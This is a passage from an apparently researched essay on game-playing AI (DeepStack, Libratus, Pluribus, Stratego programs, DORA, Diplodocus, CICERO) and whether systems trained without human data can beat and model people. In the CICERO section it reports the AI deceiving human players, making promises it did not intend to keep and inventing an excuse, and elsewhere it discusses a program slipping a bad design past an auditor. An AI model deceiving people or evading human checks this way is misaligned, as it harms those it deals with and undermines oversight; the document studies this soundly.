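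They also proved a theorem about why observations help, but only for two-player games in which a player who moves closer to a convention gives the other more reason to follow it. Both players start with some strategy and take turns switching to a best response until neither wants to change. If the starting strategies are first corrected to match observed behavior, every start that would have led to the group's convention still does, and with a suitable observation some other starts do too. The correction applies only at the start because permanently fixing a player's choice can lead to outcomes that are not stable in the original game. Suppose five players each earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice, A or B. If one of them must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, but the fifth would switch to B if free to do so.

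These results bear on the premise that developers could withhold human data from a restricted system. The more a program has learned by self-play, the less it needs to observe of its partners, and in the traffic game it needed very little. But all the partners in these experiments were programs, and the method assumes that the group plays some equilibrium. People often don't, so a few observations of them may point to a convention that nobody follows consistently. The experiments also tested coordination, which takes less knowledge of a group than exploiting its members does.

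### What the theory leaves open

In a two-player zero-sum game, the most a human model can add is the difference between what a best response earns against people and what equilibrium play earns against them. If people played rock, paper and scissors equally often and unpredictably, the difference would be zero. If they played one move 40% of the time and the other two 30% each, it would be a tenth of a point per round. Calculating the difference requires measurements of how people play, such as those from laboratory experiments, because we can't work out from the rules of poker whether a person folds too many middling hands.

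No one can deduce from payoffs which convention people follow when the alternatives are equally good. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, but the payoffs in the traffic game were the same before and after.

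## Matches against human experts in poker and other adversarial games

In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average. Researchers have matched programs against human experts to test whether a program can get close enough to equilibrium in a game as large as ordinary poker, and how much it would then win from people. They started with poker and later used war games with far more hidden information. None of the programs had trained on records of human play before the matches.

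### Heads-up poker

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and uses them with five shared cards, over four rounds of betting. The heads-up no-limit version has two players, who can bet up to all their chips. Every hand starts with two forced bets, the larger of which is called the big blind. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and professionals consider winning 50 a sizable margin.

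*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) describes a program that played 33 professionals from 17 countries in late 2016. Over 44,852 hands, the program won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, plus or minus 220 at 95 percent confidence. Most of that uncertainty came from luck. The researchers could subtract much of the luck because they knew the program's strategy exactly and could estimate the value of each deal. The corrected margin was 486, plus or minus 40. Reaching that precision without the correction would have taken about 30 times as many hands.

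The opponents may not have been the strongest or most motivated players available. The organizers accepted players who described themselves as professionals and offered prizes only to the top three. They asked each player to play 3,000 hands, but only 11 did. The best of the 11 lost an estimated 70 per hand, plus or minus 119, so that match had no statistically clear winner.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in the heads-up game. Their program, Libratus, played four leading professionals who did. The match covered 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the four split another $120,000 based on how far each finished ahead of the worst performer among them. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of the four individually.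 Treating the hands as independent, Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which corresponds to a standard error of about 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Libratus's margin is less than a third of DeepStack's, but that doesn't mean it is the weaker program. A program that plays close to equilibrium wins mostly through its opponents' mistakes, and the specialists who played Libratus lost less through theirs.

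### What DeepStack and Libratus did about their opponents

DeepStack needs very little information about the person it is playing. For every pair of cards the opponent might hold, it stores an upper limit on what the opponent can expect to win with them. When it has to act, it uses regret minimization to look for a strategy that keeps the opponent at or below all of these limits. If it finds one, the opponent has gained nothing by steering the hand to this point, whatever their cards are. When the opponent bets, DeepStack doesn't have to revise the limits or infer anything from the bet. It uses an estimate of the opponent's cards to speed up the first calculation in each betting round, but that estimate comes from its own previous calculation, not from how the person has been playing.

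DeepStack uses a neural network to estimate values beyond a certain depth, because calculating to the end of every hand would take too long. The network learned from millions of randomly generated poker situations that the researchers' software had solved. DeepStack's strategy stayed the same throughout the study, so it treated a player's last hand as it would have treated the first.

Even so, its estimated winnings varied widely among the 11 players who finished, from 70 to just over 1,000 per hand. Two of them lost significantly more than they would have by folding every hand. DeepStack could not detect that these two were weaker and did not change its play against them. It profited from their mistakes, as a sound player in Kuhn poker does when the opponent calls with a card that cannot win.

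Libratus made limited use of data from its opponents. It had calculated its strategy for the first two betting rounds in advance, using a fixed set of bet sizes, and it rounded any other bet to a nearby size in that set. Rounding $101 to $100 is harmless, but the best reply to $150 may differ considerably from the best reply to $100 or $200. A professional who noticed the rounding could look for bets that were far from any size in the set.

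To close the gaps, Libratus looked each day at the bet sizes its opponents had used most in the first round of betting. It picked sizes that were both common and far from anything on its menu, and calculated responses to them overnight. The responses that were ready by morning became part of its strategy. If the professionals kept betting $150, Libratus would have a proper answer the next day, which would work equally well against another program. Libratus pooled the bets of all four players, so this analysis could not reveal that one of them bluffed more than another.

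The overnight calculation normally let the imaginary opponent choose between the new bet size and a standard one. Sometimes Libratus left out the standard size, which amounts to assuming that an opponent who bets always bets the new amount. Brown and Sandholm write that this "can be viewed as more risky and even exploitative", so the program used such a response only if the opponent actually chose that size most of the time. This is a small piece of opponent modeling, based only on an observed habit in bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm say that, to a first approximation, Libratus did not exploit its opponents.

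The repairs matter for restricted systems because they show how a program can improve against people without modeling them. Withholding human data before the match would not have prevented them, since the program needed only a count of bets. To prevent this kind of improvement, developers would have to stop the system from learning between sessions, or at least restrict what it records.

### Six-player poker

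Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played the more common six-player game in 2019. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where it was partly developed, 13 professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker took turns filling the other five seats over 10,000 hands. In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the first test, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. It won 32 in the second, in which Ferguson lost 25. Brown told Science News, in *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, that 48 is roughly what elite professionals hope to win from weaker players.

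The statistical evidence is weaker than for the heads-up programs. DeepStack's uncorrected result had a confidence interval of ±220 after more than four times as many hands. Results probably vary more from hand to hand in heads-up play than in six-player play, but a margin of 48 over 10,000 hands would still be hard to distinguish from luck without a similar correction.

Pluribus prepared an overall strategy by self-play and refined it during each hand by looking several moves ahead, but it did not adapt to its opponents' habits. *Let's Read*, an online commentary on the research, describes the refinement as adapting the strategy, but the refinement responded to the cards and bets of the current hand. Brown and Sandholm write in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the program's strategy was fixed and ignored any habits its opponents revealed. They chose this approach because exploiting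 an opponent means risking being exploited in turn, and because existing methods needed too many hands to learn an opponent's weaknesses outside small games. The professionals, however, had time to study the program and adjust to it.

Pluribus did this without the two-player guarantee. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy can lose, and Brown and Sandholm add that there is no known efficient method for finding one. They aimed instead for a program that beats elite players in practice.

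In the heads-and-tails game described earlier, the third player loses because the other two coordinate against them. This is less of a risk in poker, because the rules forbid such partnerships and players competing for the same pot have little reason to help each other. Most players also fold early in a typical hand, leaving only two or three, so much of the play resembles the two-player game. Pluribus would have had no theoretical protection if the five professionals had secretly cooperated.

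The first test is more informative because Pluribus was the only program at the table. Seven-player DORA did badly in a similar position, when it was the only copy among programs from another training run, because a Diplomacy player needs other players' orders to fit with its own. A poker player doesn't need this coordination, so it matters much less that the others learned the game elsewhere.

### Stratego

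Stratego is a two-player war game with much more hidden information than poker. Each player arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. The player who captures the enemy flag wins. A Texas hold'em player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, whereas a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways.

In 2022 DeepMind reported DeepNash, the first program to play Stratego at expert level. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepNash learned by self-play, with a penalty for straying from a reference policy. Each time the policy stabilized, it became the new reference, and the sequence of policies moved toward an equilibrium. The references came from the program's own training, not from people. DeepNash takes the visible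 board and recent moves as input, but does not search ahead or explicitly calculate what the hidden pieces might be. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place in the rankings there.

That result overstated DeepNash's strength. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival program, point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most of Gravon's players had left by then and that DeepNash's opponents were far below the top level. Those opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for flaws that a program with a fixed strategy might repeat. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

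The rival program, Ataraxos, had a much harder test against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. He played 20 games over three weeks and earned a fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Sokota and colleagues told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he could safely reuse anything that worked. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Leaving out the draws, a player evenly matched with Niemeijer would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 such series. This calculation assumes that the games were independent. They were not, because Niemeijer could learn from one game to the next, but that should have helped him.

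Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two. Three two-time world champions also played the program in Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces a side. They lost all four of their 50-game series, although Niemeijer won 21 games to the program's 26 in one of them. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

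Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos estimates how likely each of its opponent's hidden pieces is to be of each type, using a network trained on its self-play games, where the true pieces are known. Before a move, it samples possible arrangements from these estimates and plays out each candidate move, using its own policy for both sides. It therefore interpreted Niemeijer's pieces as if a copy of itself had placed and moved them. This is generic opponent modeling, and Sokota and colleagues measured how much it contributes. The ratings below come from games between programs, and a lead of 70 points corresponds to an expected score of about 60 percent.

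| Version of Ataraxos | Rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Search as used against Niemeijer | 2218 |
| Search that guesses hidden pieces as if the opponent played at random | 2148 |
| Search with no penalty for departing from the trained policy | 1733 |

Inferring the opponent's pieces with a model learned from self-play added about 70 points, though the error ranges overlap somewhat. The last row shows the risk of relying too heavily on such a model. In the search, the program's own policy plays the opponent's side, so a move can look good merely because that policy would answer it badly. A penalty normally keeps the program close to its trained policy. Without the penalty, Ataraxos did far worse than with no search at all, which Sokota and colleagues attribute to overfitting to quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

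Both Stratego programs bluff. In one game on Gravon, DeepNash used a Scout, a very weak piece, to chase a human player's 8 as if the Scout were a 10, the strongest piece. The player moved up a Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout. Players who faced Ataraxos said that it seemed unnaturally lucky and that its opponents seemed to do whatever it wanted. Neither program had any data about how people form beliefs, even though such play can look like insight into people. The Scout bluff works like the one in Kuhn poker, because a player with a real 10 would often make the same move.

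So generic skill is enough to deceive a person about a hidden piece. This weakens the premise that such skill can't beat people in ways that matter, though perhaps not by much. Stratego players know from the rules what they can hide and what the consequences of a mistake are. But to get a bad transit design past an auditor, a program would have to know what the auditor is likely to check, which isn't set out in any rulebook.

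### How much human knowledge the designers put in

A program built without recorded human games can still contain human knowledge. Libratus's designers based most of the bet sizes it considered on the ones used most often by earlier programs, which people had designed. DeepStack trained on pot sizes chosen to resemble those in older programs' games. Starting in 2021, Vincent de Boer, a three-time Stratego world champion, looked for weaknesses in successive versions of DeepNash so that its developers could fix them. Sokota and colleagues thank several people for test games and feedback. Such testing resembles the debugging that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, in which developers' choices between versions bring information about people into a system.

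OpenAI Five had more explicit help. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and controlled all five characters on one team. Perolat and colleagues note that it beat top human players after training against a mixture of its current and earlier versions, and that it was trained with reward shaping. Its designers gave it points for intermediate achievements as well as for winning, and such points convey what people consider progress in the game. When OpenAI opened the program to the public in 2019, it won nearly all of its games, but some teams beat it.

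If these choices were responsible for the programs' strength, the matches would be weak evidence about systems trained without human knowledge. One check is to vary them, as Moravčík and colleagues did when they gave DeepStack three different menus of bets and played each version against a program designed to find weaknesses. The attacking program lost heavily to all three versions. It had won more than three big blinds per hand from each of three leading older programs, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. DeepStack's resistance to this attack therefore does not depend on one particular choice of bets, although a more sophisticated attack might still find weaknesses.

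Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a real-time strategy game with imperfect information, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The 32 to 18 score alone would be modest evidence, because an evenly matched player would do that well about 3 percent of the time, but luck cannot plausibly explain 189 to 67. The program also ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the game's public ladder.

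The objection is therefore right that "no human data" does not mean no human influence. However, the designers mostly contributed knowledge of the game, such as which bets are worth considering, which would be just as useful against a machine. A list of bet sizes contains no information about how a tired player differs from a fresh one. A program evidently does not need a human model to play better than the best humans in two-player games of this kind, and Pluribus extends the finding to a game with more players, who have little reason to cooperate.

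### What winning does not measure

The final score of a match doesn't show how well the program predicted its opponent. Ataraxos could have beaten Niemeijer 15 times even if its belief network often misidentified his pieces, as long as it played well enough on average over the possibilities. DeepStack could win without updating its estimate of a player's cards after a bet. To measure prediction, one would have to compare the programs' predictions with what people held or did.

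A score also doesn't show how much more the program could have won. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) observe in *AlphaExploitem* that the leading poker programs treat every hand as a new encounter, even in a session of thousands of hands. Their program receives a record of the earlier hands and also trains against deliberately flawed players. In a small version of poker called Leduc hold'em, it won about 1 big blind per hand from such players, compared with about 0.5 for a program that had trained only against strong versions of itself. This illustrates how much a safe strategy can fail to win, though the opponents were simple scripts and the factor of two may not apply to people.

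Experts have spent years getting rid of the predictable habits that a human model would exploit, so a model of people should help less against them than against almost anyone else. Even among professionals, DeepStack's margin varied by a factor of more than ten, which suggests how much ordinary players might differ from one another. Matches against champions are therefore a poor guide to how much a restricted system would gain from learning about people, though they are the right test of whether it can beat them.

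### Language models at the poker table

Language models are nearly the opposite of a restricted system. Their training text includes poker manuals, expert commentary and forum discussions, yet they were still weak players in spring 2026. In *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), models given an ordinary prompt lost more than 130 per hand to GTO Wizard, a program that plays heads-up no-limit poker close to equilibrium. Some of their errors were elementary. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, wrote that it held a king and a queen with no pair when it held a seven and a four, with two more fours on the table.

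PokerSkill is a set of written instructions that gives a model only the advice relevant to its current decision. Experienced players among the researchers wrote the advice, which covers about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hands. Software also describes the situation to the model and rules out unreasonable actions. This cut the losses by about half or more:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
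|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |

For comparison, the older poker program Slumbot lost 194 per hand to GTO Wizard. These figures may not hold for the stronger language models released since.

Language models' losses to an equilibrium program do not show that reading about people is no help at poker. A model that misreads its own cards is failing at something more basic than judging an opponent, and an opponent close to equilibrium has few human weaknesses to judge. A win would be just as hard to interpret. If a language model beat professionals, it might have reasoned its way to sound play or absorbed what thousands of players have written about how others bluff, and we could not tell which from the score.

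## Diplomacy: the same method with and without human data

In full Diplomacy, a program needs help from the players it is trying to beat, whereas Stratego has only two sides and poker players have little reason to help each other. Diplomacy also provides something close to a controlled experiment, because researchers at Meta built a series of programs for it with closely related methods, varying the number of players and how much the programs learned from human games.

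Each player starts with three or four units. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring region, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. When the rules forbid talking, supporting another player's unit is the only way to propose an alliance. A player who controls 18 of the 34 supply centers wins outright, but experienced players often draw. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of everyone's squares, which rewards a large lead. For example, a player with 10 centers facing four players with 6 each gets 100/244, or 41 percent.

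The programs with human data also look for good orders in a somewhat different way, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the data. For the later tests, however, the researchers retrained the main programs with the same network design.

### How DORA trains

A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a player may have up to 17 units, so there are often more than 10<sup>20</sup> combinations to choose from in a single turn. Earlier programs narrowed these down by copying people. DORA has to find the sensible combinations itself, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe a training loop that does this with two neural networks. A value network estimates how well each player will do from a given position, and a proposal network suggests combinations of orders. On every turn of a self-play game, DORA goes through these steps:

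1. It samples 250 combinations per player from the proposal network and keeps the 50 most likely.
2. It uses the value network to estimate the results of playing these combinations against each other, and runs regret matching for 256 rounds to approximate an equilibrium for that turn.
3. It looks for something better outside the list. It takes a promising combination, picks a random place on the map and changes the orders of the units around it. If the best of up to 1,000 such variations improves on the equilibrium by enough, DORA adds it to the list and solves the turn again.
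4. It usually plays according to the equilibrium, but one time in ten it picks a random combination from the list, so that it also learns about less familiar positions.
5. It trains the value network toward the value it has just calculated, and the proposal network toward the equilibrium's probabilities.

The search for variations matters because overlooking a single combination can change the value of a position. In one game, an earlier version of the program played France and rated its army in Tyrol as safe. Austria had more than four million valid combinations, only two of which would force the army out and block its retreat to the east. Human players found them quickly. The final DORA suggests the right reply without extra search. In a test of different training methods, searching near good combinations added 96 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63 percent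 against the version without it. Trying random combinations added 29.

A Diplomacy program can therefore learn from human games which orders are worth considering and which conventions other players follow. DORA's search replaces human games only for finding orders worth considering.

### Two players, no human data

In the France against Austria game, that substitute was enough to beat strong human players. The five people who played DORA ranked 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th in this variant on the website webDiplomacy. None of them had a winning record against it, although none played enough games for a reliable individual result. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria. France is the harder side and often wins only about a third of games between programs of similar strength. As France, DORA averaged 66 percent after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 7 points.

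DORA was stronger than these players, averaging 78 percent over both sides, but it was still far from an equilibrium. Besides the opponent that beat it 90.5 percent of the time, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a black-box attacker, which learned only by playing against DORA and won 77 percent of the time. Letting DORA search for extra combinations during play reduced the stronger attacker's win rate from 90.5 to 85.8 percent. An attacker has an easier task than a program aiming for equilibrium, because it doesn't need to keep its own play unpredictable.

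### Seven players

For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues had one copy of a program play against six copies of another, so an equal share is 14.3 percent. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. HumanDNVI-NPU is a relative of DORA that started self-play from networks trained on human games and used a fixed model of human play to propose orders during training.

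| Lone program | Six copies of | Lone program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% ± 2.4 |
| SearchBot | HumanDNVI-NPU | 0.5% ± 0.2 |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% ± 0.4 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% ± 0.7 |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0 |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% ± 0.7 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that conventions are involved. A single copy of either run scored many standard errors below 14.3 percent against six copies of the other, apparently because each run had settled on its own conventions. If one run had simply produced a weaker player, a single copy of the stronger one should have scored above 14.3 percent. The same pattern appears between DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU.

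The reason for DORA's low score against SearchBot is less clear. The score is only about two standard errors below an equal share, and weak play may account for some of the shortfall. A version trained from scratch without the search for variations scored 3.5 percent against six SearchBots. After further training that included the search, it scored 8.0 percent, so better tactics helped even among players with unfamiliar conventions. Against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates people, DORA scored 22.8 percent.

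More self-play could also make a program worse at playing with human-like partners, because those partners do not change along with it. HumanDNVI-NPU scored 36.3 percent against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, 34.3 percent after 100,000 and 28.4 percent after 300,000, so Bakhtin and colleagues stopped its training early.

Which convention does better also depends on which one most players follow. A lone DORA among human-like players did a little worse than average, but a lone human-like player among six DORAs got almost nothing. If the same holds for people, one person among many copies of a restricted system would be at a much greater disadvantage than one copy among many people. Nobody has tested how a person does among many copies.

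### Keeping self-play close to human play

HumanDNVI-NPU's decline suggests that human data at the start of training is not enough, because self-play gradually moves away from it. Jacob and colleagues proposed a method called piKL that keeps the human data in force while a program plans its move. It starts with an anchor policy τ, a network trained by behavioral cloning on human games. The program then looks for a policy π that maximizes

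u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ), where KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

Here u(π) is the expected score, and the sum runs over the available actions a. The KL divergence measures how far π departs from the anchor. It is zero if the two policies are the same and large if π often chooses actions that people rarely choose. Penalizing this departure is called human regularization, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

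If the other players' behavior is fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ). Suppose people choose A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, but B is worth 0.1 more on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 1, the program chooses B 11 percent of the time. With λ = 0.1 it chooses B 23 percent of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always. So a small λ lets the program correct human mistakes when the difference in value is clear. When two actions are equally good, as in a choice between conventions, the values cancel out and the program follows people's preference at any λ above zero.

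Because the other players' behavior is not fixed in a real game, piKL runs a procedure similar to regret matching for all players at once, with a penalty for each. Jacob and colleagues proved that a higher λ keeps the resulting policy closer to the anchor, and that in a two-player zero-sum game the policy ends up within λβ of an equilibrium, where β is the logarithm of one over the anchor's smallest probability. If λ is 0.001 and people choose the rarest action once in a million times, an opponent could gain at most about 0.014, so a little human regularization makes the policy only slightly more exploitable in such games.

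### Chess, Go and the value of planning

Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in chess and Go, where a standard search method, Monte Carlo tree search, already has a similar effect. It explores future moves one line at a time, favoring moves that have led to good results and moves to which a policy network assigns high probability. A setting called c<sub>puct</sub> determines how much weight the network gets. If the network was trained on human games, a high setting keeps the search close to human play.

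The chess experiments used Maia networks, each trained on roughly 10 million online games by players of similar rating, and added a short search of 50 steps. They measured how often the program's top choice matched the human move and how often the program beat the same network without search. The results below are for the Maia trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, with draws counted as half a win.

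| Weight on the human network | Human moves matched | Score against Maia without search |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% |

At most settings, search made the program much stronger and slightly more human-like. This appears to contradict the earlier finding that letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier test's settings, which came from a standard chess engine and gave the human network too little weight. In Go, a network trained on about 73,000 professional games matched 57.8 percent of human moves without search and 58.5 percent with the best search setting. With that setting, it also beat the version without search 87.6 percent of the time. KataGo, a leading Go program that learns by self-play, matched only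 35 to 43 percent.

Search improved accuracy more for stronger players and for longer games. For players rated 1100, the best setting added 0.2 percentage points. For players rated 1900, it added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. This is probably because strong players plan ahead when they have time to think, so a program that plans ahead predicts them better. Generic skill helps predict people when they reason well, but the gains are small compared with the gap of at least 15 points between KataGo and the network trained on human games.

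In no-press Diplomacy, a program using piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders as well as the cloned network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, it was about 5 percent better in score and 6 percent in accuracy than unregularized search. In a mixed pool of eight programs, it averaged 32.9 percent against 31.3 percent for a version without the penalty, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors. Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly improve on the predictions of cloning alone.

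Self-play programs did much worse at prediction. DORA's top choice matched the human order for a unit 29.1 percent of the time, and HumanDNVI-NPU's 37.8 percent. A random guess for a unit with 26 possible orders would be right about 4 percent of the time, so DORA had learned a good deal about what people do just by learning which orders make sense. HumanDNVI-NPU predicted people rather poorly even though it did very well against human-like programs. A program can evidently follow human conventions well enough to win without predicting most human orders.

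### Diplodocus

PiKL uses one value of λ for all players, so it assumes that they all depart from typical human play to the same degree. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues replaced this value with a range in a method called DiL-piKL, for distributional lambda piKL. While planning, the program treats each player as a random draw from a population that runs from close imitators of typical human play to players who care almost only about the score. It makes its own final choice with a very low λ, so it plays to win while modeling the other players as fairly human.

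The researchers then replaced regret matching in DORA's training loop with DiL-piKL. They started from networks trained on about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy and kept the human anchor fixed throughout. The resulting program, Diplodocus, had two versions. During training, λ could be 0.01 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-High, and 0.0001 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low. Twenty observations were enough in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, but nobody tested how few human games would have been enough for Diplodocus.

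In a pool of other programs, each program's score depended on how it used human data. The six programs below all had the same network design, and each score has a standard error of 1 point.

| Program | Role of human data in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% |
| BRBot | Opponents that imitate people | 18% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point and fixed proposals | 20% |
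| Diplodocus-High | Starting point and constant penalty | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Starting point and constant penalty | 29% |

Starting from human play added little when the self-play that followed was not regularized toward it. On a held-out set of about 630 human games, the unregularized programs DORA and DNVI diverged from human play as training continued. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while its accuracy at predicting human orders stayed high. Using DiL-piKL only during play, with networks trained purely by imitation, barely helped, so the regularized self-play was essential.

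However, the pool probably favored Diplodocus. Five of the eight programs in it used DiL-piKL, and one of them had also trained by self-play with a similar method. The table shows that Diplodocus plays well with similar programs, but not necessarily with people.

### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore arranged 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games and corrects for the strength of their opponents and the countries they played.

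| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The researchers caution that the results are too uncertain to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but they played only three games between them. The effect of human data is more certain. The three programs that used it averaged about 25 percent over 150 games, about 12 points more than DORA, with a standard error of about 4 points. The tournament did not include DNVI, so it can't show whether using human data only at the start of training would have been enough to do well with real people.

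The conditions also differed from ordinary play. The contractor who ran the tournament ended about the first 80 games too early. The researchers paid players by the hour to remove any reason to collude, but this also gave the players less reason to try hard. Players were anonymous, so they could not learn a particular opponent's habits from one game to the next, which experienced players normally use to choose their allies. One expert who later studied the games considered Diplodocus-Low's reasons for changing alliances quite predictable and "potentially exploitable".

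Three experts reviewed games from all four programs without knowing which was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, though they disagreed about which version, and one expert called Diplodocus-Low very weak. They agreed that DORA was poor. According to one, it seemed "to misjudge what humans are likely to do" and didn't allow for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another expert noticed that DORA attacked too many neighbors at once, without considering that this would turn them against it. These mistakes are failures to predict people, and a population of DORAs would not have punished them in the same way. But the experts also saw easily avoidable blunders unrelated to other players, so human data may have helped with tactics too.

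BRBot had the most directly exploitative training of the four. It learned to maximize its score against networks that imitate people. Bakhtin and colleagues think this made it rely on bad moves that these networks make more often than people do. One expert thought BRBot succeeded mainly when its neighbors made severe mistakes. Its score was still about two standard errors above DORA's, so even a fairly crude human model may have helped considerably in this game.

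The tournament supports the premise that generic skill is not enough to beat people in ways that matter, if those ways include gaining influence in a group. DORA was still far from helpless. It did better against six people than either DORA run did against six copies of the other, perhaps because people vary and make mistakes and so don't coordinate almost perfectly, as six identical copies do.

### CICERO and negotiation

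In the original game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises aren't binding. Meta's CICERO (2022) played this version, negotiating in language it had learned from human games. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) says CICERO combined a language model with strategic reasoning and competed successfully against people. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) rates its play as competitive with people's, while the survey *AI Deception* (2023) states that it beats human experts.

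*Should I Trust You?* (2025) rates its play as competitive with people's, while the survey *AI Deception* (2023) states that it beats human experts.

A good record against people doesn't show how much a program's messages helped, since Diplodocus came first in its tournament without sending any. Press reports nevertheless credited CICERO with skill at negotiation and trickery. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tried to measure its persuasion, deception and cooperation separately from its wins. The researchers extracted the intentions expressed in messages and compared them with the orders players then gave. Persuasion is hard to identify this way, because a player who follows a suggestion may have planned the same move anyway. As the title indicates, CICERO's cooperation did not match its victories. That would make sense if much of its success came from tactics, which a program can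 learn largely without human data.

There is better evidence that CICERO misled people, although Meta had tried to make it honest. *AI Deception* describes a game in which CICERO, playing France, made a commitment it never intended to keep. In another game, as Austria, it agreed not to attack Russia and then attacked. When a player asked where it had been, it made up an excuse about a girlfriend.

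These cases may have different causes. People make excuses like that one, so a program that learned to write from their messages could produce it without any strategic purpose. A broken agreement doesn't require a plan to deceive either. One of the experts who reviewed Diplodocus-Low thought that it reconsidered its alliances every turn, and a program that did this would often break its promises. A commitment that the program had no plan to keep is harder to explain without deception. The damage to the human player may still be the same in all three cases.

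Later work has also used CICERO to protect people. *Should I Trust You?* uses a reward model from CICERO to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive, judging deception by what one side gains and the other loses. Much of that calculation concerns the board, so generic skill may help to detect a bad offer even when it doesn't help to write a convincing one.

Research on Diplomacy has since turned to general language models. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* classifies individual messages by tactic, because many earlier studies looked mainly at who won. It also reviews evidence that language models and people can negotiate differently, and that changing the prompt can shift a model from cooperative to adversarial negotiation without retraining. Since a new prompt is about as small a change as a developer can make, this fits Kumar and Garrabrant's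 claim that a system that models people needs little alteration to manipulate them, at least when the system has already learned from human text.

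## Training against many different opponents and partners

DORA practiced only with copies of itself, so its poor result in the Diplomacy tournament doesn't show how well a program would play with people after practicing with many kinds of artificial players. If such practice can substitute for exposure to people, developers gain little by withholding human data. Varied opponents are supposed to expose a program's weaknesses in a competitive game before a real opponent does, and varied partners are supposed to keep it from depending on a single convention in a cooperative one.

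### AlphaStar's league

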